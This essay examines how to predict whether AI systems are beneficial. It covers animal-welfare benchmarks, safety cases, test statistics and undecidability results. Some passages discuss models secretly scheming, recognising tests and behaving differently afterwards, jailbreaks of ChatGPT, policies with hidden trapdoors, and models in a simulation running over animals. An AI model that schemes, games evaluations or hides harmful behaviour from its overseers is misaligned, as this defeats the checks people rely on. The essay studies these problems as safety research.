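In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret proposes "sentientist" coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). The AI would pursue what all the sentient beings it could affect would agree they want if they had much longer to think, in better circumstances. To work out what a squirrel would want, for example, the AI would build a model of the squirrel's mind and improve the model, without changing the squirrel itself.

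Moret argues that designers can't leave the AI to decide whose wishes count, because it needs an answer before it can start extrapolating. Moret imagines a CEV that includes only men. After ideal reflection, men might care about women as much as about themselves, but nobody would take that chance if they could include everyone. Animals are in a worse position than the women in this example, since people tend to care less about beings that are unlike them, and factory farming shows how badly people can treat them. The number of beings affected could also become enormous, because a human-centred superintelligence might spread wildlife to other planets or run vast simulations that contain suffering minds.

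Future beings would join the extrapolation only once they existed. Otherwise, the AI could raise its score by creating huge numbers of minds with very easily satisfied wishes. Moret thinks the beings already included would see this danger and avoid creating such minds. But seeing the danger would not be enough to stop a faction that could gain votes by creating minds that agreed with it.

One objection is that a lion's extrapolated volition might favour hunting. Moret answers that the prey's wishes would count too, and that no wish is stronger than the wish to escape unbearable suffering. Another objection is that giving animals equal consideration would be undemocratic, because most people would probably vote against it. Moret replies that everyone a decision affects has a claim to representation, including those who can't vote.

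Moret is less sure that anyone should try this in practice. A system designed to value digital minds might create a great many of them and then fail to detect that they were suffering. A mistake that reversed the goal would be worse still. People who wanted a human-only version might also resist, and leave animals worse off than if nobody had tried.

The comparison with men makes a strong case for giving animals such as the hens some weight (a w above 0), but it doesn't determine how much. It is also hard to say what an extrapolated squirrel would want, because no squirrel could understand the answer, so the "distance", in Yudkowsky's terms, is huge. But the wish to avoid agony needs almost no extrapolation, and Yudkowsky already trusted uncertain volitions more as a reason to stop something. A designer could combine the two ideas and use animals' volitions to veto severe suffering but not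 to steer everything else.

### Doubts about sentience

Moret would include any entity that has a non-negligible chance of being sentient. One way to do that is to multiply the chance that a being is sentient, p, by the weight it would deserve if it were, m:

w = p × m

Moret reports wide agreement that vertebrates are sentient, so p for a hen should be close to 1. Suppose instead that the farms held a creature we thought as likely as not to be sentient, with p at 0.5 and m at 0.2. Then w is 0.1 and the expected result is zero, but the actual result would be either a gain or a loss of 1 million. "Neutral on average" would therefore poorly describe what the designer expects.

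Software makes the problem much worse because it is easy to copy. Suppose the system relied on 10 billion copies of a program. Suppose also that, if the program were sentient, each copy would lose 0.1 unit and its welfare would count as much as a person's. A 1 in 1,000 chance of sentience would then be enough to cancel the people's entire gain. No one can estimate such a small chance reliably, and a tenfold error in either direction would reverse the verdict.

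A designer can still make a useful forecast without choosing a value for w. For example, the forecast could be that the system is beneficial if a hen's unit is worth less than a tenth of a person's, and harmful if it is worth more. People can check that claim against the farms' records and then supply their own w.

### How language models treat animals

Since 2025, researchers have tested how much weight language models give to animals. That year, Kanepajs and colleagues presented the original AnimalHarmBench, which combined 50 kinds of animal with 50 general scenarios to see whether models' answers could encourage harm. Its scoring was biased because, as Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* explains, models lost marks for helping with illegal animal rescues, while legal practices such as intensive farming counted as neutral.

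*An empirical review of the Animal Harm Benchmark* reports that the benchmark's developers renamed its second version ANIMA in May 2026. This version judges the reasoning in an answer by 13 criteria. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.72 out of 1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.65. The score of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from 0.555 to 0.723 after researchers trained it on 3,000 extra synthetic examples, so a developer can change these scores with little extra training.

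The meaning of the scores is less clear. One question was whether to save a farmed pig or a wild boar. Haiku chose the boar because farmers can breed more pigs, and the AI judge marked this as prejudice. Gemini, Google's model, passed with the answer that it depends on your ethical framework. A reader on the forum where Sentient Futures published the results saw nothing wrong with Haiku's answer, and pointed out that species can be a good guide to things that matter morally. Whoever writes the marking scheme has to choose moral weights, just as the designer of the egg system does.

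Luong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?*, tested whether models keep their views when a user argues back. They ran 1,088 five-turn conversations with each of seven models. A typical conversation began with an ordinary question, such as which anti-bark collar to buy. The user then asked directly about the animal's welfare and spent three turns arguing from cost, custom or what most people think. Claude Opus 4.7 held its position best, scoring 0.76 out of 1, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did worst, scoring 0.31. Models defended pets (0.60) more firmly than wild animals (0.52), farmed animals (0.46) and invertebrates (0.40).

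The exact scores are not very reliable. The three human experts who checked a sample barely agreed with one another, and the AI judge's scores were on average 0.27 higher than theirs. A Claude model also wrote the opening scenarios, which may have helped Claude recognise the welfare issues in them. The order of the four animal groups is more credible because it was the same for all seven models.

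A model's actions can differ from its statements. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) gave ten models booking tools and requests that never mentioned animals. For a user who wanted an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, a model could book a bullfight or a flamenco show. Choosing at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided it 64.7% of the time, and GPT-5.5 only 19%. The researchers had deliberately made the harmful option the closest match to each request, so these results don't show that the models preferred cruelty. Telling the models that they worked for a travel company that cares about people, animals and places raised the rates by 17 to 77 percentage points.

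*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models driving tractors in a simulated corn harvest would use fuel to spare animals. When an animal blocked the way, a model could either swerve, which usually used 2 of about 200 units of fuel, or drive over the animal without penalty. In one version, the instructions said that the crew's score included its morality, without defining the word, and told the model to behave as a moral agent should. The other version left this out. The table gives the share of encounters in which each model drove over the animal, for the eight models with comparable results.

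| Model | Instructions mention morality | Instructions don't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The models could work the controls, since they almost never hit the rocks, which would have damaged the tractor. For most models, the instructions mattered far more than the choice of model. Even adding four lines about how the tractor works, with no mention of animals, raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from about 3% to 18%. Turning off Haiku's step-by-step reasoning raised its rate from 4.5% to 94.3%, even with the moral instructions in place.

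All nine models ran over wild animals more often than farmed ones, and boars more often than pigs. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models were partly protecting the farmer's property. When asked hypothetically, Haiku had said it would save the boar, so its answer predicted its driving poorly.

This was a game, and some models identified it as one in their reasoning. They might take more or less care with a real tractor. Even so, these results suggest that the weight a model gives to animals varies with its instructions, the task and what it must give up to be kind. A forecast needs to specify these conditions as well as the model.

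### What the companies' principles say

The companies' published principles don't specify these weights. Anthropic's constitution lists the interests of non-human beings that matter morally among many things for Claude to consider, and treats Claude's own moral status as uncertain. It doesn't specify how to weigh, for example, the welfare of hens against cheaper eggs for people. OpenAI's emphasis on human intent protects animals only as far as the humans concerned want to protect them.

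Animal Ethics' *Why current language models should align* argues that no way of training a model is neutral. Developers who train a model to avoid racism and sexism but not to consider animal suffering are assuming that animals' interests can be ignored. Regulators have begun to take an interest. The travel-agent researchers note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists non-human welfare as a systemic risk.

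### A floor for humans

Because people disagree so much about values, a designer might begin with something almost everyone wants. In his 2026 essay *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel distinguishes "warm" alignment, in which an AI shares our goals, from "cold" alignment, in which it never does anything horrible to us, whatever it wants. He calls the cold kind "acatastrophe" and treats it as the minimum. The next aim is abundance, which means meeting everyone's basic needs, followed by more exotic futures in which humans might choose to become something else.

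Goertzel argues that an AI can be beneficial without fully sharing human values. An AI with alien tastes might never harm us and might gladly help, whereas most people who have caused massive destruction shared broad human values. He rejects AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that we give superintelligence maternal instincts, because our survival would then depend on the hardest kind of alignment. He would rather rely on systems that people can inspect, audit and govern collectively, and argues that his own decentralised design is the best bet.

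The floor is a good target for prediction because people can tell whether humanity has survived without first agreeing on w or on how to average the villagers' wishes. But Goertzel also counts "ruining" our lives as a catastrophe, and somebody would have to define "ruining" before it could go into a formal specification. Not everyone accepts the floor's focus on humans, either. Goertzel's friend Dan Faggella would welcome a sufficiently worthy successor to humanity, so he wouldn't necessarily consider the end of human control a failure.

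Defining a goal clearly also doesn't establish how likely it is to be achieved. Goertzel concedes that terrorists might need only a modest AI to make a devastating biological weapon, that a state might reproduce his network's advantages elsewhere, and that rich participants might take over the network's governance. He thinks a catastrophe is unlikely but gives no probability.

The floor does not directly protect non-humans, because Goertzel defines catastrophe by what happens to people. The egg system would pass with 100 million hens or with 100 billion, although with 100 billion the net result would be negative for any w above 0.0001. A data centre full of suffering digital minds would also pass, as long as the humans outside were safe.

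A wider floor could rule out suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has happened on Earth, which Moret most wants to prevent. People wouldn't have to agree on exactly how much weight to give hens or digital minds, because even a tiny weight would justify preventing suffering on that scale. But they would need a way to recognise suffering in minds very unlike their own, and nobody has one for artificial minds.

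## What counts as a reliable prediction

A designer who has chosen a floor still has to predict that a system will stay above it. "The system will be beneficial" is too vague for anyone to rely on, because its maker could reconcile it with almost any outcome. The forecast for the heating controller was much better, because it answered four questions:

- What will happen? The room will stay between 17 and 23 degrees.
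- Over what period? From the first few steps until somebody turns the controller off.
- On what assumptions? The outside air is at 0, the radiator works, and nobody leaves a window open.
- What would show that the prediction was wrong? One reading of 24 while those assumptions held.

The designer has to state the assumptions beforehand. Otherwise, they could excuse any failure by adding a condition afterwards, such as "as long as nobody opens a window". Predictions stated as probabilities are also harder to prove wrong. If the designer expects the radiator to keep the room warm on 999 nights in 1,000, one failure is weak evidence against the forecast, but ten failures in a month would be strong evidence.

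### Inside the computer and outside it

The proof that Yudkowsky wanted would cover only the AI's cognitive processes, which suit proofs because a computer's processor is highly deterministic. But the AI would pursue its goal according to its beliefs, and if those were false, it could do great harm without violating the theorem.

Goertzel called an AI with this kind of guarantee "internally Friendly" and one with good effects on the world "physically Friendly". He was interested in the first mainly as a step towards the second, which he thought was even harder to prove. As an extreme example, he imagined aliens who destroy any planet that produces a being with an IQ over 1,000. Building an AI that intelligent would then get everyone killed, even if it were internally Friendly.

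A designer can rule out such aliens by assumption, and Goertzel thought that was sensible as long as the assumption was explicit. He also worried more generally that all our science extrapolates from a finite number of observations. In the 1800s, somebody could have used the accepted laws of physics to prove that nuclear weapons were impossible. This is a good reason not to claim certainty about a superhuman AI, but it doesn't rule out estimating a useful probability, since engineers make good predictions about bridges without a final theory of physics.

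The gap is also a practical problem for ordinary machines. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of mathematical guarantees for AI, quotes a critic's example of the Perseverance Mars lander, which landed successfully in 2021. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no proof that the craft would land, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer.

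An internal guarantee is still valuable because many predictions about what an AI will do in the world depend on its goal, and they all fail if that goal changes unexpectedly.

### Knowing the destination but not the route

Deep Blue's programmers could expect it to win without knowing its moves, and people can make the same kind of forecast about one another. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Garry Kasparov playing chess against a lesser grandmaster, Mr G. A weak player can only guess that the next move will be the best one he can see, so he would guess the same move for either man. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his forecast of the result, by making him give a higher probability to final positions in which Kasparov has won.

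Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns and doesn't need to know where the journey starts, but he is confident that they will arrive. To be confident, he has to believe that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough.

The same reasoning can predict a bad outcome. If Kasparov has taken a bribe to lose, his skill makes a loss more likely, because he will know how to lose without anyone noticing. People have good evidence of a trained model's skill but much weaker evidence of its goals, since nobody wrote its goals into the program.

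Benefit also differs from a win at chess, because the effects of a general system never reach a final position and people disagree about how to score them. How the system reaches a result matters too. Kasparov's opponents can't object to how he wins if his moves are legal, but a friend who drives along the pavement to reach the airport may hurt people on the way. Goertzel's G can include such harm because it scores a whole stretch of history.

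Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, adds that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. An AI agent with internet access and a bank account has far more ways to affect the world. The chess analogy works best for a system whose goal people can check and which has few ways to affect anything else, such as a program that can only send proofs to a proof checker. It works much less well for a general assistant.

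### Five kinds of assurance

Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe a trustworthy assurance as one based on a procedure that an AI passes only if it is safe. They contrast this with the hope of an alchemist who assures you that the Philosopher's Stone will turn lead into gold but has no idea how. Most real assurances fall between the two. The table ranks five kinds of assurance from strongest to weakest, using the heating controller as an example.

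| Kind of assurance | Example | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no proof | With the outside air at 0, the room never goes above 23 after the first few steps | An assumption is false |
| Sound bound | The chance that the radiator fails to cope at some point in 30 nights is at most 3% | An assumption is false, perhaps about the climate |
| Converging estimate | The radiator fails to cope on 8 of 10,000 simulated nights | As above, or the simulation has missed some rare weather |
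| Statistical estimate from tests | The radiator coped on all of 300 real nights | The tests were lucky, or later nights are different |
| Informal argument | The controller is simple and its maker is careful | Almost anything |

The 3% is the sum of 30 chances of at most 1 in 1,000 each, so it is an upper limit, and the true chance may be much lower. A converging estimate gets closer to the right answer as the computer runs more simulations, but it can be too low at any given point. For instance, the first 100 simulated nights may not include a very cold one.

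*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses a finer scale, from 0 to 10, to rate verifiers, which are procedures that check whether a system meets a specification. Improvised tests are at level 1 and standard sets of tests at level 2. Methods that would cover every possible input if they ran forever start at level 6. Level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure, which can be a proof that it is zero, and level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read and check. According to the paper, strong guarantees need at least level 8, at which a method can also report how much it has not yet covered.

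These rankings are about how much an assurance establishes if its assumptions are true. A proof based on a bad model of the weather may be worth less than a month of tests in a real house. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. Suppose the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, and somebody proves from the model that a system will be safe for n steps. We should then believe that it will be safe in the real world with a probability of at least

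(1 − ε)^n

If ε is 1 in 10,000 and n is 10,000, that is only 37%, even though the proof contains no mistakes.

### What a clean test record is worth

Developers of today's most advanced models rely heavily on tests. Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p, and that one trial has no influence on another. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the 95% upper limit on p, we set that chance to 5%:

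(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. If the true failure rate were higher than that, the system would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 trials.

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be good enough for a system that somebody will use ten times, but it means a million failures if people use the system a billion times. To show that the failure rate is at most one in a billion, testers would need 3 billion trials without a failure, which is three times as many as the system's total uses.

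Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, its failure rate is "probably" less than one per million miles. Here "probably" means with about 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is three failures per million miles.

All this assumes that the trials are like later use. Suppose they represent 99% of later uses well, but the other 1% are of a kind that nobody tested. The tests set no limit on failures in that 1%, so the limit for all uses rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, or 11 million failures in a billion uses. Such a distribution shift can happen even after a good test. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them. They think developers should assume that the shift will happen, because powerful AI will itself create new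 situations.

Some users look for failures. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A failure rate of one input in a million offers little protection once somebody posts that input online. A model that recognises tests could also behave well in all of them and differently afterwards, and running more of the same tests would not reveal this.

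Theory can extend what tests establish. Suppose a car looks for obstacles with both a camera and a laser scanner, and each misses 1 in 1,000. If the misses are independent, the car will miss one obstacle in a million. Testers can check each sensor with a few thousand trials, while testing the pair directly would take about 3 million. But thick fog could blind both sensors at once, so somebody has to justify the assumption of independence. That assumption would be very hard to justify for two copies of the same language model.

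### Checking a forecaster's record

People can also judge a forecast by the record of whoever made it. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and so on. Suppose it rains on 20 days out of 100, and three people forecast the weather:

- Ann gives a 20% chance of rain every day.
- Bea gives an 80% chance on 20 days, 16 of which are wet, and a 5% chance on the other 80, of which 4 are wet.
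- Cal is certain of rain on the 20 days when Bea says 80%, and certain that the other 80 will be dry.

Ann and Bea are both perfectly calibrated, but Ann's forecasts are useless to someone deciding when to take an umbrella. The Brier score measures both how calibrated and how informative forecasts are. It is the average, over all days, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), so lower is better. Ann scores 0.16, Bea 0.07 and Cal 0.08. Cal picks the wet days just as well as Bea, but he scores worse because he was certain on the 8 days when he was wrong.

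We can compare these forecasters because it rains often. Suppose instead that one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.01%. The chance of 20 years without a catastrophe is 82% if the first expert is right and 99.8% if the second is. We would therefore learn very little from 20 such years about which expert to believe, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 100. Their records on more common events, such as minor accidents, would provide some evidence, but someone who predicts minor accidents well may not predict catastrophes well.

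### Safety cases

No single proof, test or forecasting record is likely to be enough for a general system. A safety case combines different kinds of evidence in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965 and that industries such as aerospace and car manufacturing have also used it.

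The argument starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones until each has evidence to support it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) studies an example whose main claim is that deploying an AI system would not create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. This depends on two smaller claims: that the system wouldn't help people carry out known kinds of attack, and that it poses no risk of new kinds. Nobody can test a system for an attack that nobody has thought of, so the second claim relies on people spotting a new kind of attack after release and taking the system offline within seven days. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", which are reasons a step in the argument might fail.

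If a conclusion depends on every step, small doubts soon add up. When the steps are independent, our confidence in the conclusion is the product of our confidence in each step. A more cautious method is to add up the doubts and subtract the total from 1, which gives a lower limit even if the steps are related. With seven steps at 95% each, the first method gives 70% and the second gives 65%. Barrett and colleagues found that 95% confidence in a seven-part fragment of the cyberattack case requires about 99.3% confidence in every part. A full case has many more parts, and 100 independent steps at 99% each give only 37%.

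A low figure means that the argument fails to establish that the system is safe, not that the system is dangerous. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion can help a lot. If each argument has a 90% chance of being sound, there is only a 1% chance that both are unsound.

Confidence in a safety argument is also different from the level of risk it estimates. Suppose a safety case puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million, we are 95% confident in the argument, and the chance is 1% if the argument is wrong. The overall chance is then about 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times the figure in the safety case. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so making the estimates within it more precise would hardly improve the overall estimate.

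### Safety cases for frontier AI

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It covered scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. The company argued that a model could cause severe harm this way only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic understanding of its own situation. The company then used tests to argue that Gemini didn't have both.

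Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, praised the company for setting out its argument explicitly, but found serious gaps. The safety case didn't define "severe harm". It covered "internal deployment" without specifying whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also didn't describe what behaviour would show that the case was no longer valid, even though developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that Gemini was supposed to lack.

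The reviewers also challenged the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody had hidden anything. The crash is a good counterexample to the idea that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm, but because it was an accident, it is weaker evidence about how much stealth a scheming model would need. The reviewers judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked such stealth in those tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack it in real use.

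More broadly, Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on tests of a finished model. The case for an aircraft's safety depends on careful decisions throughout its development as well as on tests. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely approves a decision somebody has already made. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) partly addresses this criticism. It recommends requiring structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal, because new and more capable models can behave in unexpected ways.

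In its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic set out to describe the existing level of risk rather than to argue that its models were safe. It found a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk that Claude Opus 4's own misaligned actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In February 2026 Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, excluding harm that people caused deliberately. METR (2026) reviewed that report and agreed with the conclusion, but thought several of the supporting claims were weak. It also said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but it isn't available when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

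When Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5.1, it changed its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low rather than very low". It cited its August 2026 risk report, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes as 186 pages long, and greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. A conclusion that changes with the evidence is better than safety that exists only on paper. But "low" and "very low" aren't probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. One reader might take "very low" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000.

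A safety case can also be convincing without anyone in charge understanding it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that a good case is weaker evidence than it used to be that its writers understood the system, because people now work under time pressure and AI can write the documents. The paper proposes that decision-makers show they can explain the argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it, and that they list whatever they don't understand.

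They worked through this method for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people, but haven't yet tried the tests on real decision-makers. A company like that would also benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, but frontier developers don't currently give their customers one.

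## What theory says cannot be predicted

With more time and money, decision-makers could learn some of what they don't yet understand about a system, but other gaps may be permanent. Computer scientists have proved that no method can answer certain questions about every program, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can know the long-run effects of any act. People often misread these results. A proof that nobody can predict every system does not rule out excellent predictions about some systems.

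### Programs that no method can check

A program halts if it eventually finishes. Some programs obviously halt and some obviously don't, but others are hard to judge. For example, a program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, and stops if it finds one, runs forever if and only if the hypothesis is true, so determining whether it halts means settling the hypothesis.

The halting problem is to find one method that takes any program and any input and always determines correctly whether the program will halt. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. Suppose there were one, called H. Somebody could then write a program D that takes another program's code as its input and does the following:

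1. Use H to find out whether that program halts when it receives its own code as input.
2. If H answers yes, loop forever.
3. If H answers no, stop.

When D runs on its own code, it loops forever if H predicts that it will halt, and halts if H predicts that it won't. H is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no method can determine, for every program, whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and some don't. For example, no method can determine for every program whether it accepts exactly one password. Rice's theorem covers only behaviour, so anyone can still check whether a program's code is under 100 lines long.

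*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to harm. For any program P that can't hurt anyone while it runs, one can write a new program that runs P and then harms people. The new program is harmless only if P never halts. A checker that could always tell harmful programs from harmless ones would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

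They then assumed that a superintelligent machine could run any program, with the state of the world as its input, and had at least one way to harm people. They concluded that no control strategy could both stop such a machine whenever it would do harm and let it act whenever it wouldn't.

The best reply is *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, but designers work on particular ones. No method can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, engineers have proved that an operating system works as specified. Designers can restrict themselves to programs that come with a proof.

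Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this, arguing that such proofs work only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty couldn't be so restricted. CSER answered that even a very capable AI needn't run arbitrary programs. A person with a pencil and enough paper could also carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing the ones they do.

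A design could let the AI run whatever code it likes on a sealed computer that switches off after an hour. Every program would end within the hour, so nobody would have to solve the halting problem. The designer would still have to prove that the computer was sealed and worry about what the AI did with the results.

The controller that Alfonseca and colleagues proved impossible also has to block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. They concede that approximate methods could make the error rate as small as we like but never zero. A controller that blocks every program it can't prove harmless would never let a harmful one run, provided its proofs are correct. Its only errors would be blocking some harmless programs.

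*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that nobody can check whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. It proposes building models from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned, and making sure that every model halts. Starting from proven operations is the right approach, rather than trying to check finished models, although nobody has built anything like today's general models this way.

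### Systems that change themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to self-modification. No algorithm can determine, for every system and every rule by which systems change, whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change. Having a second AGI supervise the first doesn't help, because the supervisor needs checking too. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate, and that such a system is no longer general.

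The theorem is sound, but the conclusion is too strong. If the heating controller can edit its own thresholds but must keep both between 19 and 21 degrees, it will always switch off above 21 and on below 19. Its behaviour can therefore keep changing forever while the designer's prediction of 17 to 23 degrees remains correct.

If Gumbau Mezquita replied that this controller is narrow and that a real AGI would change itself without limits, the result would depend on a definition of AGI that rules out any limit a designer might set. A more serious difficulty is that a useful limit for a general system would be far harder to find than a range of thresholds. Löb's theorem is a separate obstacle for a system that tries to prove that its own proofs are trustworthy.

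### Predicting a smarter mind

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) claims that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any human, even if they know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction. If a person could predict all the system's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system, which contradicts the premise that the system is smarter than any person.

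The proof shows at most that no unaided person could foresee every decision. A person might still predict a decision by running a copy of the system first, or by noticing that it has only one legal move. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance, and he quotes several people who think we could predict quite a lot. For instance, we know enough chemistry to be confident that even an arbitrarily smart agent couldn't turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents.

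He nevertheless concludes that AI can never be 100% safe, which may be true but doesn't follow from this proof. A pocket calculator multiplies better than its maker, who can't predict its answers without working them out. But the maker knows it won't make a phone call, because it has no transmitter. A superintelligence with internet access would have few such limits, so the problem is much worse in practice than the theorem alone implies.

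Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* reaches a similar conclusion by defining complete control as the ability to predict an AI's actions fully and ensure it meets safety requirements in all possible scenarios. By that standard, nobody has complete control of a car either. Haider recommends managing the risks instead, as people do with cars, by monitoring systems and catching harmful behaviour early.

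### The cost of checking

Strictly speaking, undecidability doesn't apply to a real computer, because its memory is finite. If we run an isolated machine until it returns to an earlier state, we know that it will repeat itself forever. But a memory of only 300 bits has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the obstacle in practice is the amount of computation needed to check a real machine. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) notes that the same obstacle applies to today's language models, which have finite precision and can only take in a limited amount of text at once.

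Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, shows how much computation it can take to prove a policy safe. Yao takes a logical formula with on/off inputs and turns it into a policy that is safe only if the formula is true for every setting of those inputs. One setting that makes the formula false proves the policy unsafe, but a computer has to try every setting to prove it safe by brute force. With 60 inputs, a computer that tries a billion settings a second needs about 37 years, and each extra input doubles the time.

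Cleverer methods are much faster on many formulas. A method could be fast on all of them only if two classes of problems, P and NP, are the same. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check that quickly. Most experts believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no method can quickly verify every policy of Yao's kind.

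Several recent papers describe barriers like this one, and they need different assumptions:

- Agarwal argues that no fast method can check every neural network of a standard type, which requires P ≠ NP.
- Yao also describes policies with a hidden trap that opens only with a secret key. To argue that nobody can find the trap, Yao assumes that the cryptography is secure.
- Gumbau Mezquita classes the checking of a single finite system as PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory. This rules out a fast method if P ≠ PSPACE, which is a weaker assumption than P ≠ NP. To claim that the check must take exponential time would need a stronger one.
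- Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a proof that checking simple properties of one kind of transformer, the design behind today's language models, is EXPSPACE-complete. That needs no unproved assumption, because mathematicians already know that such problems have no fast general method.

Until recently, people could have relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n on/off variables to meet a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Under the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the worst cases, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm for a separate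 refutation that Anthropic (2026) published, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*.

The refutation removes the support for barriers that rest on this hypothesis, but not for those that need only P ≠ NP, which remains an open question. The undecidability results depend on neither assumption. The refutation also doesn't make verification fast. A method that took 2^√n steps would refute the hypothesis, but with 10,000 variables it would still need 2^100 steps, which is far too many to run.

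All these barriers concern the worst case, as Großmann acknowledges. Yao defends this focus, arguing that a capable AI with bad goals would search for situations its designers had missed. That is a good reason to demand safety on every input. But the complexity results are about the worst system as well as the worst input, and a designer can avoid systems that are hard to check.

Yao is much less convincing in claiming that safe policies take up no volume in the space of possible policies, so that training would almost never find one. The heating controller has a range of safe thresholds, and in Yao's own experiment, only 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) had a hazard below 1%, but a set with no volume would be expected to yield none.

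### What a checker can give up

Agarwal argues that an alignment checker can have any two of three properties, but not all three. A sound checker never approves a misaligned system, a complete one never rejects an aligned system, and a tractable one is fast. Exact solvers are sound and complete but can be extremely slow. A program that approves everything is fast and complete but useless, because it also approves misaligned systems.

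Part of Agarwal's argument is about limits on evidence rather than computing power. Agarwal imagines systems that take a number between 0 and 1 and output 1 if it is above a threshold θ. A system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. An aligned system with θ = 0.04 and a misaligned one with θ = 0.06 give the same output unless the input is between 0.04 and 0.06, so tests on other inputs can't distinguish them, however powerful the tester's computer is.

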